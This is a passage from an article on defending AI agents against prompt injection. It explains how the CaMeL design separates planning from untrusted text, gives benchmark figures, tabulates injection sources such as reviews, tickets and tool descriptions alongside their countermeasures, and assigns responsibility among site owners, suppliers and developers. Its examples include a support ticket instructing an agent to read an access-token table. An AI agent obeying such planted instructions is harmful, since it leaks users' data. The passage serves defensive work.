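4. The interpreter fetches the invoice and records who may see it, in this case the shop's staff and the customer who placed the order.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is among those people.

If the ticket contains an instruction to read the table of access tokens, the quarantined model may follow it but can return only a number. The program has no step that reads the table, and nothing in the ticket can add one. An attacker could instead enter another customer's order number. The program would then fetch the wrong invoice, but the check in the last step would fail, and the interpreter would block the email or ask the developer.

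This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, but it reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. These figures are from 2025, and newer models might write better programs.

Some jobs fit the design badly because the plan depends on what the untrusted text contains. If a developer asks an agent to fix whatever the latest crash report describes, the agent can't write the full program before it reads the report. Someone also has to write the rules on who may see which data, and overly strict rules bring back the stream of approval requests. CaMeL also doesn't stop a planted ticket from making a summary false, since a false sentence can pass through every permitted step.

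Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run their whole system, including the model. Companies that use a ready-made code editor can't rebuild it this way, but they may get related designs from their suppliers. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which also controls the flow of information to block injections by fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. SOPGuard, the origin-tracking system for browsing agents, needs no plan in advance, so it suits open-ended browsing better.

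### Matching measures to sources

No single measure suits every source, partly because different people control them. The table pairs each one with measures that address its main weakness.

| Source | Suitable measures | Who can apply them | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and other page text | Limits on which sites the agent may contact, or tracking data by origin | The browsing agent's developer | False summaries, and leaks within one site |
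| Pages copied by a help chat | Finding reviews with a program such as UGCBuster and leaving them out, or using the tool role | The plugin's maker and the site owner | Reviews that pass for the site's own text |
| Support tickets and forms | A reading model without tools, and credentials limited to the sender's records | Whoever builds the ticket system | Tickets sent to the wrong queue |
| Analytics and error reports | Passing on only checked fields, and limits on network destinations | The tool's supplier and the agent's developer | Missing details, and time spent on invented crashes |
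| Outside scripts and page tools | Keeping scripts off order pages, and distrusting WebMCP labels | The site owner and the agent's developer | A compromised script that the page can't work without |
| Code repositories | One repository per session, with a token for that repository only | The developer who uses the agent | Leaks through other connected tools |
| Tool descriptions | Version pinning, and new approval after a change | The client's developer | A description that was malicious from the start |

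The measures in the second column stop many attacks before they reach the model, so they are a better first step than a classifier. Marking and classifiers are still worth adding where an agent has to read free text, as long as nobody treats them as a reason to give the agent more powers.

### Who is responsible

Companies often treat prompt injection as someone else's problem, as Sentry, Atlassian and the makers of agent frameworks did in their responses. Each made a reasonable point about what it couldn't control. A fairer division of responsibility would start from what each party can see and change.

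The site owner decides where strangers can write, which of their text the site's chatbot copies, and which outside scripts run on the pages. The owner can't see what a shopper's browsing agent is allowed to do or what it read earlier. It's unreasonable to expect a small shop to check every review for text that might mislead an unknown agent, but removing obvious injection attempts is part of ordinary moderation.

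The tool supplier knows which fields in a result came from outsiders, information the agent usually lacks. For example, GitHub can tell whether the author of an issue has push access, and it used that knowledge in Lockdown mode. A supplier should pass such information on, offer narrow credentials and make the safer setting the default. But the supplier can't judge whether a customer's combination of tools is safe, because it can't know which other tools the customer has connected.

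Only the agent's developer can check the whole combination automatically, because the developer's software assembles the context, receives every planned tool call and can refuse to carry it out. Most of the measures in this section are therefore the developer's job, including confirmation dialogs that the model can't influence. Chrome for Developers also recommends regular attack tests, and monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as sudden jumps in token use, so that a company can notice an attack that got through.

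A business that builds its own agent takes on this role, perhaps without realising it. Anthropic got its best results with probes and a tool-call classifier that run in its own products. Someone who connects the same model to a database with a few lines of code may have neither safeguard, and should base their plans on the figures for the unprotected model.

The user chooses what to connect and approves the agent's actions, so they are partly responsible for a poor choice, such as giving an agent the owner's database password to save time. But the user often can't see the planted text, the full tool description or how a stranger's email became an internal issue.

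The market does not reliably make the parties who can limit the harm responsible for doing so, because an agent with fewer restrictions is more convenient and the person harmed may be someone else's customer. Companies that distribute agents could set minimum requirements. Google says it may update the Chrome Web Store rules to cover agents in browser extensions, but its June guidance still contained only recommendations.
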